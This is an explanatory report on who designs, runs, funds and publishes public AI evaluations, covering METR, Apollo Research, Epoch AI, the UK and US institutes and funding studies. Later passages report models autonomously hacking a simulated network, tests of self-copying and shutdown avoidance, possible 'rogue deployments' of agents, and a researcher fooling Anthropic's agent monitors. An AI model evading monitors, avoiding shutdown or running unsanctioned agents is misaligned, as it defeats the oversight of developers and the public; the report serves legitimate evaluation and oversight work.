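# Who builds and pays for public AI evaluations: nonprofits, governments and for-profit firms

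## What a public AI evaluation is and who could pay for it

An AI evaluation is a test or structured assessment of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Developers, the companies that train AI models, evaluate their own models and report some of the results in a system card, which they publish with the model. Outside organisations that run evaluations are called third-party evaluators, whoever pays them. Most of the third-party safety evaluations that anyone can read have come from nonprofits and government institutes, funded by donors and taxpayers. That may be because these organisations happened to start first, or because of something about evaluations themselves.

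*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) roughly defines an evaluation, in its simplest form, as a set of tasks that someone gives a model and then scores. The paper is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. A single question or problem is called a test item. Software can score a multiple-choice item directly, but a person or another language model has to grade an open-ended answer, usually against a written rubric. The evaluator also has to draw out the model's real ability, which is called capability elicitation, because a model that refuses a task or misreads a clumsy prompt will look weaker than it is.

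Evaluations differ in what they measure. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and propensity evaluations measure how likely it is to behave in a certain way. In safeguard tests, or red-teaming, testers look for ways around a model's protections. In a human uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have, for example, only internet search.

### One test, from question to result

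In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a government department, wanted to know whether an AI model could break into a properly secured company network without human help. A test for this is a dangerous-capability test, because the ability would cause serious harm if misused.

AISI built a simulated network, Zero Energy, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency. An earlier simulation had copied a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy had stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in, so a model could succeed only by finding a route the designers had not put there. AISI tested three OpenAI models on the network with their cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which the institute published on 1 December, reports that the two models in the title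 broke in on every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A technical paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), came out the same day.

GPT-6.2 Astra made twelve attempts to hack a test network, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also reports that the model benefited from a setup error that gave it a head start and from having no security team watching the network. The test is therefore good evidence of a jump in ability but much weaker evidence about what a user of the public product could do to a real company. The $50 covers the computing for one run and leaves out the cost of the staff who designed and built the network.

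### What makes an evaluation public

In this report, a public evaluation is one whose results are open to anyone, along with enough of the method for outsiders to judge them. The definition doesn't depend on who pays, so it includes a test that a company funds and publishes in full but excludes one whose findings a government funds and keeps private.

*What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes a minimum that evaluators should disclose about their methods. Canada's innovation department, ISED, wrote the post as a member of the international network. It says evaluators should state what the test is for, how it works, which model they tested and in which settings, how uncertain the results are, and any conflict of interest, including their relationship with the developer. To show why uncertainty matters, the post gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly,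 which has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 89%. That is the range to expect if the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

ISED also accepts that evaluators should withhold some things. Questions about making weapons are themselves hazardous, and a detailed account of how testers got round a model's safeguards would serve as instructions for doing it again. Even harmless questions can lose their value once they are online, because later models may be trained on the same questions they are tested on, a problem evaluators call contamination.

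Keeping questions secret does not always improve a test, though. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of developers, evaluators, customers, regulators and funders. When the simulated evaluator kept its questions and scoring weights private, scores moved closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and further from it on a few. They offer this result as a source of hypotheses, and it should not be treated as more than that.

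An evaluation can therefore be public even if its questions are private, as long as the evaluator explains how it made and checked them. A one-line statement in a system card that an outside firm tested the model and found nothing alarming would not meet the definition.

### Five roles in one evaluation

Doing an evaluation involves at least five jobs, each of which determines something different. The table compares the Zero Energy test with an invented case in which a different party does each job.

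| Role | What it settles | Zero Energy | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | What to measure and how to score it | AISI, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre | A university group |
| Running it | Settings, number of attempts, handling of errors | AISI | A for-profit testing firm |
| Paying for it | Whether the test happens, and whether anyone repeats it | The UK government | A charitable foundation |
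| Granting access to the model | Which version, with which safeguards, for how long | OpenAI | The developer |
| Publishing the result | What outsiders learn | AISI | A government institute |

Several institutions can divide the work of one evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several government institutes. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Staff from Kenya's institute co-authored the test report, but this does not show that Kenya could have repeated the test alone.

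In the same study, which covers twelve African evaluation projects, groups that controlled a test's design but not the computing, data, funding and model access behind it were at most partially independent. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the provider cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. They count free credits from a technology company as only partly the evaluator's own. Treating grants this way is reasonable while the grant lasts, but it is less useful for judging what happens when the grant runs out and the donor has to decide whether to renew.

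Evaluators also need access to the model, which money alone does not guarantee. Anyone can download and test a model whose developer has released its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). With a closed model, the developer decides who gets access, and outsiders need its cooperation to test the model without safeguards. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on licensed private bodies that would check AI systems, says that outside evaluations of frontier companies, those with the most capable models, typically happen when the company opts in or when it commissions and pays for them. In both cases the company controls the terms. Access may also be partial. Most third-party evaluations of frontier AI have not given evaluators access to the developer's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments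 for Frontier AI* (2026), and this can make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the developer's internal safeguards are sufficient.

### The organisations and the possible payers

Six kinds of organisation can fill these roles. The first is the AI's developer. Nonprofits, such as the evaluator METR, have no owners to receive profits. Universities design many tests and benchmarks. Government institutes include AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. For-profit firms sell testing or related services. Public benefit corporations, such as the developer Anthropic, are for-profit companies whose charters also commit them to a public purpose.

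An organisation's legal form does not determine whether it publishes its results. Irregular, a for-profit security firm, published its results on an OpenAI model in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The firm judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

Nor does the legal form reveal who pays. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a proposal for outside auditing of the scores that developers advertise, favours nonprofit auditors on a mixture of company, government and donor money, with no single funder that an auditor could not afford to lose. The possible payers are in fact quite varied:

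- Donors can give grants, and governments can spend tax revenue.
- The evaluated company can choose and pay its evaluator, which is the developer-pays model.
- Several developers can pay into a pooled fund, and a separate body can then choose the evaluators.
- A customer, insurer or investor can buy an evaluation before taking on a risk.
- An evaluator can spend its own investors' money, in the hope of attracting paying clients later.

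### Four routes for developing a test

The fullest treatment of who should do what in AI evaluation is about designing evaluations. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a research memo from Oxford University's AI governance initiative, describes four ways a new evaluation can be developed.

1. A government institute develops it in-house. This protects sensitive information, allows the use of classified material and keeps the companies at a distance. It is expensive, and it does nothing to help other evaluation developers grow.
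2. A government institute develops it jointly with contracted experts. The institute gains specialist knowledge and keeps oversight, but it pays for the coordination as well as the work.
3. An institute, a foundation or an AI company funds a third party, which develops the evaluation independently. More groups can enter the field, try experimental methods and replicate one another's work. The funder sees less of the process, so quality control and public accountability suffer.
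4. The AI company develops it. The company has the expertise and the model, and the work costs less. It also has an interest in a favourable result.

Thurnherr and colleagues use two groups of criteria to choose between the routes. The first group concerns the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent the evaluation is, and whether the people developing it have good reason to want the harm prevented. The second concerns the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily a public body could check that the finished evaluation works. A decision-maker first identifies the actors that can do the job, then chooses one that is fast, efficient and independent enough for the stakes. If that actor's interests differ from the public's, someone else must be able to detect a bad test.

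Under the memo's criteria, responsibility for evaluating biological weapons risk can depend on what is being tested. The memo assigns government the evaluation of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon, if testers need deep access to the model and possibly classified data. An uplift study can test whether a model helps a novice use public information, which takes people who know the biology but no secrets or unusual access. For that kind of study, the memo would have public bodies fund several third parties, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop evaluations that others can verify.

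It gives the same answer for tests of cyber misuse that need only ordinary access to a model. Nearly two years later AISI built Zero Energy itself. That test needed models with their safeguards off, so building it doesn't flatly contradict the paper, but it does suggest that the criteria leave a good deal to judgement. The authors say the criteria are not a detailed algorithm. The authors included staff of AISI and of two third-party evaluators, Apollo Research and SecureBio, the sorts of body that would hand out or receive the money under the third route.

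Thurnherr and colleagues argue that AI companies should pay most of the cost of evaluating advanced models because those companies stand to gain the most from them. They are wary of having the companies also run the evaluations, because of the conflict of interest, and they add that a third party that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a conflict too. They suggest that governments cover some of the cost of entering the field for two to four years, then mainly oversee a private market.

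### Two claims to test

That timetable treats public funding as a stage that the field will grow out of. Whether it will depends on two claims.

One explanation is that nonprofits and governments dominate public evaluation because they started first. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht writes that there are "good historical reasons" for the close ties between evaluation organisations and the funders of AI safety work, since safety-minded funders kept the organisations alive in the early days. An early lead can become a lasting arrangement, which economists call path dependence. But Leicht adds that the money also let evaluators study longer-term risks that the narrow commercial market for testing could not cover, and this second explanation doesn't depend on timing. If it is right, donors and taxpayers could still pay for most public evaluation even if many for-profit firms entered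 the field, because a firm has trouble charging for a result that everyone can read for free.

The second claim is that liability and due diligence will make developers pay. Liability is a legal duty to compensate people one has harmed, and due diligence is the checking a buyer, insurer or investor does before taking on a risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, in *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024), named liability, regulatory enforcement and market initiatives as three structures through which evaluations could help hold companies to account. On this view, a developer that might have to pay for a disaster, or that cannot sell or insure its product without evidence of safety, will buy that evidence. But the developer may decide that its own staff can produce the evidence more cheaply than an outsider, or it may pay an outsider, show the report to its lawyers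 and insurer, and never publish it.

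## Who builds and funds today's evaluations

Both claims assume that nonprofits and governments produce most public AI evaluation. Whether they do depends on what one counts, because the answer is quite different for system cards, outside safety tests and public leaderboards.

### The tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to its evaluator and funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, meaning that the developer evaluated its own model. Other evaluators conducted the remaining 166 or so, a little over two per card.

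Developers often run tests that other people wrote. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company. If a developer runs the exam on its own model and reports the score, the evaluation is internal when classified by who ran the test, but half nonprofit and half commercial when classified by who designed it. The count also gives a single benchmark score the same weight as a long attempt to break a model's safeguards, and it misses anything outsiders published after the card came out.

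Few outside evaluators appear in the cards, and the same ones recur across developers. In some cases, a developer funds an evaluator that helps test its models. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds much of the work.

Some of that repetition would happen by chance. If twenty evaluators each picked a funder at random from a list of thirty, some of them would almost certainly pick the same one. But the researchers found significantly more concentration than random allocation would produce, so chance is a poor explanation. Several others are possible. A few donors may have arrived early and stayed, or hardly anyone else may have wanted to pay for this kind of work.

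The map shows only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. The field is less concentrated than it looks if the missing funders are small and varied, and less independent if the missing payments come from developers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that builds and runs benchmarks, discloses a good deal but still leaves gaps. It lists its engagements in *Support Us*, including work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but says it may omit those under $30,000. The list also includes METR, for a software engineering benchmark that Epoch built in 2025. A donor to METR could therefore have helped pay for an Epoch benchmark without being named as a funder of it.

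### Outside safety tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a few specialised private evaluators and a few government bodies that do outside testing of frontier models for serious risks. The private evaluators include METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. "Private" here means non-governmental, since METR and SecureBio are nonprofits and Irregular is a for-profit firm. The UK institute's Zero Energy test and Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra are current examples of this testing.

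A list of published tests may understate how much testing firms do. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer grants deeper access, it typically uses a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public, and it can influence whether the results are published. Under such contracts, commercial evaluators could be doing a lot of testing that outsiders can't count.

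Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says philanthropy has helped fill the funding gap so far but is unpredictable and insufficient. The article argues for a pooled fund, and stressing the shortfall helps that case. Its description of who has been paying still fits the system-card map, where philanthropic sources recur beside corporate and government ones.

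### Bias, privacy and other social impacts

Safety researchers are not the only outsiders who test AI models. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers and outsiders report on seven topics:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
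- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

One study examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which were entirely third-party. Each received a score from 0 to 3 on each topic: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little method, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

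Some of that gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies topic by topic, kept the peer-reviewed ones, and added leaderboards and papers that team members had flagged. A paper found by searching for bias evaluations will nearly always cover bias in some detail, whereas a developer's report scores zero on every topic it skips. The scores also measure how fully someone described a test, not how good the test was.

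The finding about what developers and outsiders can each report is more robust. Anyone with access to a released model can test it for bias or harmful content. Only the developer knows how much computing power went into training, or how many people labelled the data and on what terms. About 8% of the developers' reports covered that labour, and outsiders reported almost nothing about it. More funding for third parties would not fix this, because they don't have access to the information.

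Developers sometimes stay silent for reasons other than difficulty. Their reporting on environmental impact fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. The team also interviewed ten people from commercial and nonprofit developers in September 2025. One said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid environmental figures because they do not want to look bad. Nonprofit developers were on average no more forthcoming than companies in the reports they released with their models.

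The study left out the work of METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute because those evaluations cover other subjects, such as biosecurity. It therefore can't show who dominates safety testing. It does show that universities, a large group missing from the premise, do much of the outside work on social impacts along with nonprofits.

### Benchmarks and leaderboards

Counting individual test scores gives nearly the opposite result from the system cards. Evaluation Cards is an open project that collects reported benchmark results in one database. Its live site, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, held 134,652 results in November 2026, 92% of them from third parties.

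The two counts are consistent because a system card usually covers one model or a few, while a leaderboard operator can produce hundreds of results by running one benchmark on hundreds of models. One such operator, the company Artificial Analysis, combines several benchmarks into a single index for comparing models. The database also takes much of its content from leaderboards and common testing software, so outsiders were bound to account for a large share of its results. Counting benchmarks instead of results is no more reliable, because the site lists 311 benchmarks under one family name, aiXamine, and only one under several others.

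Many of these scores probably don't meet this report's definition of a public evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed an earlier version of the database, with 101,955 results from 30 organisations, and found that 96.5% of the unique results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answer. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' entries contained none. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the database didn't capture, but readers can't check the scores from the entries alone.

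Hardly anyone repeats a test to check the reported results. For 98.2% of the pairings, only one party had reported a result. Of the 181 groups of comparable scores that included more than one organisation, 94 showed differences above the researchers' 5% threshold.

The share that came from developers alone also varied by subject. It was 15.1% for agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, and only 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The low safety figure seems to support the idea that outsiders do the safety work, but only for standard benchmarks, which they can run on a released model. It provides little evidence about tests like Zero Energy, for which the developer has to switch off the safeguards.

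The 92% does not show how many of the third parties are companies. The closest data on commercial involvement cover who writes the benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025, and sorted the benchmarks' authors by where they worked.

| Authors' affiliation | All highlighted benchmarks | New in 2025 | New in 2025, highlighted by Western developers |
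|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 43.9% | 49.3% | 64.5% |
| Academia | 39.0% | 33.0% | 27.9% |
| Nonprofit | 10.1% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| Government | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The remaining authors were independent or had another or an unclear affiliation. The table shows that government staff write almost none of the benchmarks that developers advertise. "Industry" includes both AI developers' employees and people at firms that sell data or testing, so the table isn't evidence that commercial third parties write most benchmarks.

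The sample favours tests that make a product look good, because Baack and colleagues drew it from press releases and company blogs and left out model cards, where more of the safety material appears. They found that 63.2% of the benchmarks each appeared in only one developer's announcements, and they argue that companies highlight benchmarks more to present a narrative of progress than to allow comparison. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* points out that Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis independently test models after release, but that the wider community more often cites other scores.

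### Who can run a test without help

Government involvement is also concentrated in a few institutes. Adan and colleagues reviewed the records of three joint tests by ten government institutes in 2024 and 2025. Singapore and the UK led and ran models in all three tests, while the United States and Japan each did both in one. Australia ran models in two tests without leading any, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office each ran them in one.

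Canada, like Kenya, has no recorded model runs in any of the exercises. Canada is rich, so national income can't fully explain this. Both countries may have agreed to do other work, and the reports may describe the leaders' contributions more fully than everyone else's.

The division of work can affect an evaluation's quality. In the 2025 test of AI agents, the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the scoring, and tended to do worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya, which supplied the Kiswahili expertise, did not control the scoring tools. The people best placed to notice the errors had little power to fix them, though it isn't clear from the records that this arrangement caused the errors.

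A project doesn't always need a large budget to be independent. Adan and colleagues rate two of the twelve African projects in the same study as highly independent. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a Hewlett Foundation grant for a speech recognition study that needed about 20 hours of processor time. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of labelled social media posts, with volunteer annotators and no dedicated funding, using their own computers and some paid cloud services.

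Evaluators have less control when they test the most advanced closed models. Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services. Several co-authors worked at OpenAI, which also provided free credits. The team controlled the design and could publish, but the companies could have ended its access. None of the twelve projects documents access to a model before its release or to the inner workings of a closed model, and all of them relied on time-limited resources.

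### A narrower premise

Among outside tests for severe risks in frontier models, most of those with public results come from a small group of specialised organisations. Most of the prominent ones are nonprofits or government institutes, and their known funding comes repeatedly from the same philanthropic, government and corporate sources, in some cases including AI developers. The claim that most are nonprofits or government institutes is based on a short list of evaluators, which is weaker evidence than a full count and leaves out confidential commercial work.

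AI developers run most of the tests reported in their own system cards, and people in industry write more of the benchmarks that developers advertise than any other group does.

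## How nonprofits and governments became the first outside evaluators

METR, one of the few specialised safety testers, began as a project inside another nonprofit. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and joined the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which the AI researcher Paul Christiano had founded. In episode *34* (2024) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Barnes recalled that she and Christiano started by asking what a good AI company should do and where evaluations would fit in. The work grew into a team called ARC Evals. According to METR's *Updates*, the team left ARC at the end of 2023 and became an independent nonprofit under its present name.

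### The first tests

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI invited ARC Evals to join the outsiders it was recruiting to look for problems in the model. Anthropic also gave the team early access to its model Claude. ARC Evals tested whether such models could get hold of money and computing power, copy themselves to other machines and avoid being shut down, and found that GPT-4 was bad at this.

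That finding came with a large caveat: the team had not tested the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task). ARC said it would need to do both before anyone could rely on its judgement of the released model. METR quoted the caveat when it later explained that its early work consisted of informal pilots. Barnes told AXRP that GPT-4 was limited enough for the team to say something reasonable anyway, but only by making assumptions.

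The team had no right to access or to publish. It worked under non-disclosure agreements and could afterwards ask the company for permission to publish related research. Barnes said that METR therefore had "very little ability" to provide oversight, and that nobody should have thought it was checking on the companies for the public. Outsiders learned about the GPT-4 test mainly from OpenAI's own system card.

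ARC Evals also helped create a use for its tests. From late 2022, Barnes, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk worked on what AI companies should promise to do as their models became more dangerous. This led to responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to stop building more capable models once they reach a certain level of danger, unless it has protections in place. Anthropic, which had been developing similar ideas, published the first such policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions. A company with such a policy needs a way to tell when a model has reached that level, which is what ARC Evals was trying to measure.

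METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free model access. It says independence helps keep its research accurate. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of these companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company. The rule probably costs METR a lot of money, since these companies employ many people who are wealthy and worried about AI risk.

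### Who paid the nonprofits

Large grants reached METR more than a year after the GPT-4 test. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by the nonprofit TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research institute RAND. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million, which METR calls its first funding on an institutional scale. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, roughly four times its share of the 2024 grant. Its donors now include several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

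Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them, started in London in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. It had some initial funding, paid less than competitive salaries, and operated under the legal umbrella of another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities. In its launch post, it said it was $1.4 million short for its first year and could make good use of another $7–10 million. That June, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with a long-standing interest in AI risk, recommended a grant of $1,535,480, according to its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* lists a further $2,178,700 in May 2024.

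Apollo had not committed to remaining a nonprofit. Its founders thought they might sell audits, red-teaming or tools for examining models' internals, and said the choice would depend partly on how much philanthropic money was available. They were wary of the incentives that selling would create and would have preferred to be funded entirely by donations and public money. A commenter on the launch post, assuming the work would become lucrative, asked why they were not starting a company. Apollo became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, citing growing demand for its evaluations.

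Epoch AI is better known for benchmarks and data on AI trends than for testing unreleased models. It is the clearest example of dependence on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving, the name that Open Philanthropy adopted in 2025. They run from $1.96 million in June 2022 to $22.7 million in October 2026 and add up to about $47.8 million. The other listed donations with a stated amount come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 96% of the total. The list leaves out gifts under $70,000, but it would take a great many of those to change that share much.

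Unlike METR, Epoch also does paid work for developers. It says it charges at least as much as industry consultants and spends any profit on its mission, mainly on public research. The earliest developer projects on its list date from 2024, when it had already received more than $9 million in donations from Open Philanthropy. They include FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for.

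### The government institutes

The British government started with far more money than any of these nonprofits. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. The taskforce hired researchers who had worked at AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

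The United States announced an institute the same month as Britain's and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024. Its first head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, whose nonprofit had just spun off ARC Evals. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

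| Recipient | Date | Amount | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | June 2022 | $1.96 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch AI | April 2023 | $6.9 million | Open Philanthropy |
| UK taskforce, later AISI | April 2023 | £100 million | UK government |
| Apollo Research | June 2023 | $1.5 million | Open Philanthropy |
| US institute, now CAISI | 2024 | Up to $10 million | US Congress |
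| Apollo Research | May 2024 | $2.2 million | Open Philanthropy |
| METR | October 2024 | About $17 million | The Audacious Project |
| METR | Six months to August 2026 | About $71 million in commitments | Various donors |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | $22.7 million | Coefficient Giving |

The amounts cover different periods and kinds of work, so the table is a rough guide to scale, not a ranking. The UK money, for instance, was for a programme that did more than test models.

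Neither government had a law requiring developers to hand over unreleased models. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to give the UK early or priority access to their models for research and safety. The US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. An executive order from the Biden administration required developers to report the results of their safety tests to the government, but Barnes doubted that it could make them run any tests, or run them well. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

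The companies had reasons to agree. Government testers can draw on people with security clearances, who know things about nuclear and biological weapons that no AI company is allowed to know. Governments were also deciding at the time whether to regulate AI, and developers probably preferred a voluntary arrangement to a legally required one. This second motive is an inference from the timing, but it would help explain why companies that competed on almost everything else all agreed.

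The two institutes published joint findings on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 a month later. The British institute still publishes tests of named models. In December 2026 it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its simulated company network. In 2025 CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on ability, cost and security. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without the company's cooperation.

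In a June 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Barnes said that these institutes have to work within a political mandate and cannot be sure they will exist in a few years, whereas METR has no particular reason to disappear when an administration changes. Barnes also thought that developers found it easier to try something informal with a nonprofit, because working with a government brings in lawyers and government-relations staff. METR does have ties to governments, however. It counts the British institute among its partners and funders, and it earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, which helps to enforce the EU's AI law.

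### What developers gave and what they got

Besides access, developers gave evaluators free tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers charge customers per token. An evaluation in which a model works for hours on hundreds of tasks can use a very large number of them.

A theft gives some idea of how much this free access is worth. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers got hold of a credential it used to run one developer's public models. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 in credits that the developer had given METR for free. That is about two-fifths of Open Philanthropy's startup grant to Apollo. METR's staff did not notice at first, partly because they were used to heavy usage and strange error messages. METR was also not paying for the tokens, so it had no bill on which to spot the theft and no natural limit on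 its spending.

The $600,000 is what a customer would have paid for the tokens. Supplying them presumably cost the developer less, but the arrangement is still a substantial subsidy from the companies that METR evaluates. METR has written that several of them also give it free access for general research when it is not evaluating for them. Under its policy against taking developers' money, no company pays METR's salaries, but it might not be able to carry on as before if the companies withdrew their support. It could still pay for computing and use models with public weights.

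Protecting access to unreleased models also costs money. METR may hold credentials for models without their usual safeguards, records of a model's hidden reasoning, and details of release dates or internal incidents. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy with six levels of secrecy, which applies even to information about its funding and its relationships with AI companies. In May 2026, hackers who may have been looking for a way into frontier models probed METR's public systems. During the same period, METR had accidentally left some output from non-public models accessible through a bug in its website. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the hackers had used it. Donors also fund the security lead METR has since hired and the extra help it has bought from an outside security firm.

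By 2026 METR was getting much more access than it had for GPT-4. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it.

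For the same report, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. A real model would have found this much harder, because monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR published both findings, which is some evidence that access and free tokens have not stopped it from criticising the companies that provide them.

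Developers also benefit, because they get technical advice, early warning of problems, and an outside assessment they can point to when they release a model. The assessment is more persuasive because the evaluator did not charge for it, so METR's refusal of payment helps the companies as well as the public. Developers keep some influence, if only because the evaluator needs to stay on good terms with them. METR showed several of them its account of the two security incidents before publishing it, and made minor wording changes in response.

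### Why hardly anyone was selling evaluations

Almost nobody in this exchange sold anything. The companies wanted evaluations but had no reason to pay an outsider full commercial price for them. Barnes told AXRP that companies were more likely to ask METR to evaluate a model than to offer spare resources for the good of science.

Developers had no legal duty to have their models tested by anyone else. Even if one had wanted to buy a test, the seller would have had very few other customers. METR lists only five companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A seller that lost one of them over an unwelcome result would have lost a large part of its market.

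It was also unclear what such a firm would sell. In 2024 Barnes described METR's main job as working out what evaluations should be. METR might run an evaluation as practice if a developer asked for one, but it had no polished service to offer. Barnes could imagine several eventual arrangements, including one in which a for-profit firm ran the tests and the government kept it from getting sloppy. But someone had to develop the tests first, and a company would have struggled to charge for research that might not work.

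The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) heard similar complaints about AI evaluation in general when it asked for public comments on AI accountability in 2023. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (March 2024) summarises the obstacles commenters described: too few qualified evaluators, a lack of money, data and computing power, and no agreed standards. Some commenters feared that auditors would go easy on the companies that hired them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argued that companies might avoid hiring rigorous auditors at all.

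The agency concluded that the federal government should support independent auditing and red-teaming. It suggested that the government could help evaluators get access to AI systems, pay for education and research, offer prizes, and supply data and computing power. It also wanted the government to build its own ability to run evaluations in case private auditors did not do enough. It said policymakers urgently needed to decide the order of these steps.

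This is good evidence of what people in the field believed in 2023 and early 2024, but weaker evidence that they were right. Many of the comments were about AI systems in general, not just frontier models, and some of the commenters had a stake in the answer. Anthropic, for example, told the agency that the people who knew how to red-team worked inside private AI companies, an argument that also favors leaving the work to those companies. ARC Evals, itself an evaluator, also submitted a comment. Hardly anyone had tried to build a business evaluating frontier models, so this evidence doesn't show that a commercial evaluator would have failed.

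### Competing with developers for staff

The shortage of people has outlasted some of the other problems. To judge a company's argument that its model is safe, METR needs researchers who understand how the company trained the model, and the company would like to hire those people too. Barnes said in the 2025 interview that METR roughly matched the cash that AI companies paid, but it could not match their shares. Barnes joked that METR's staff got "imaginary impact equity" instead. As the companies' valuations rose, that difference became worth a great deal of money.

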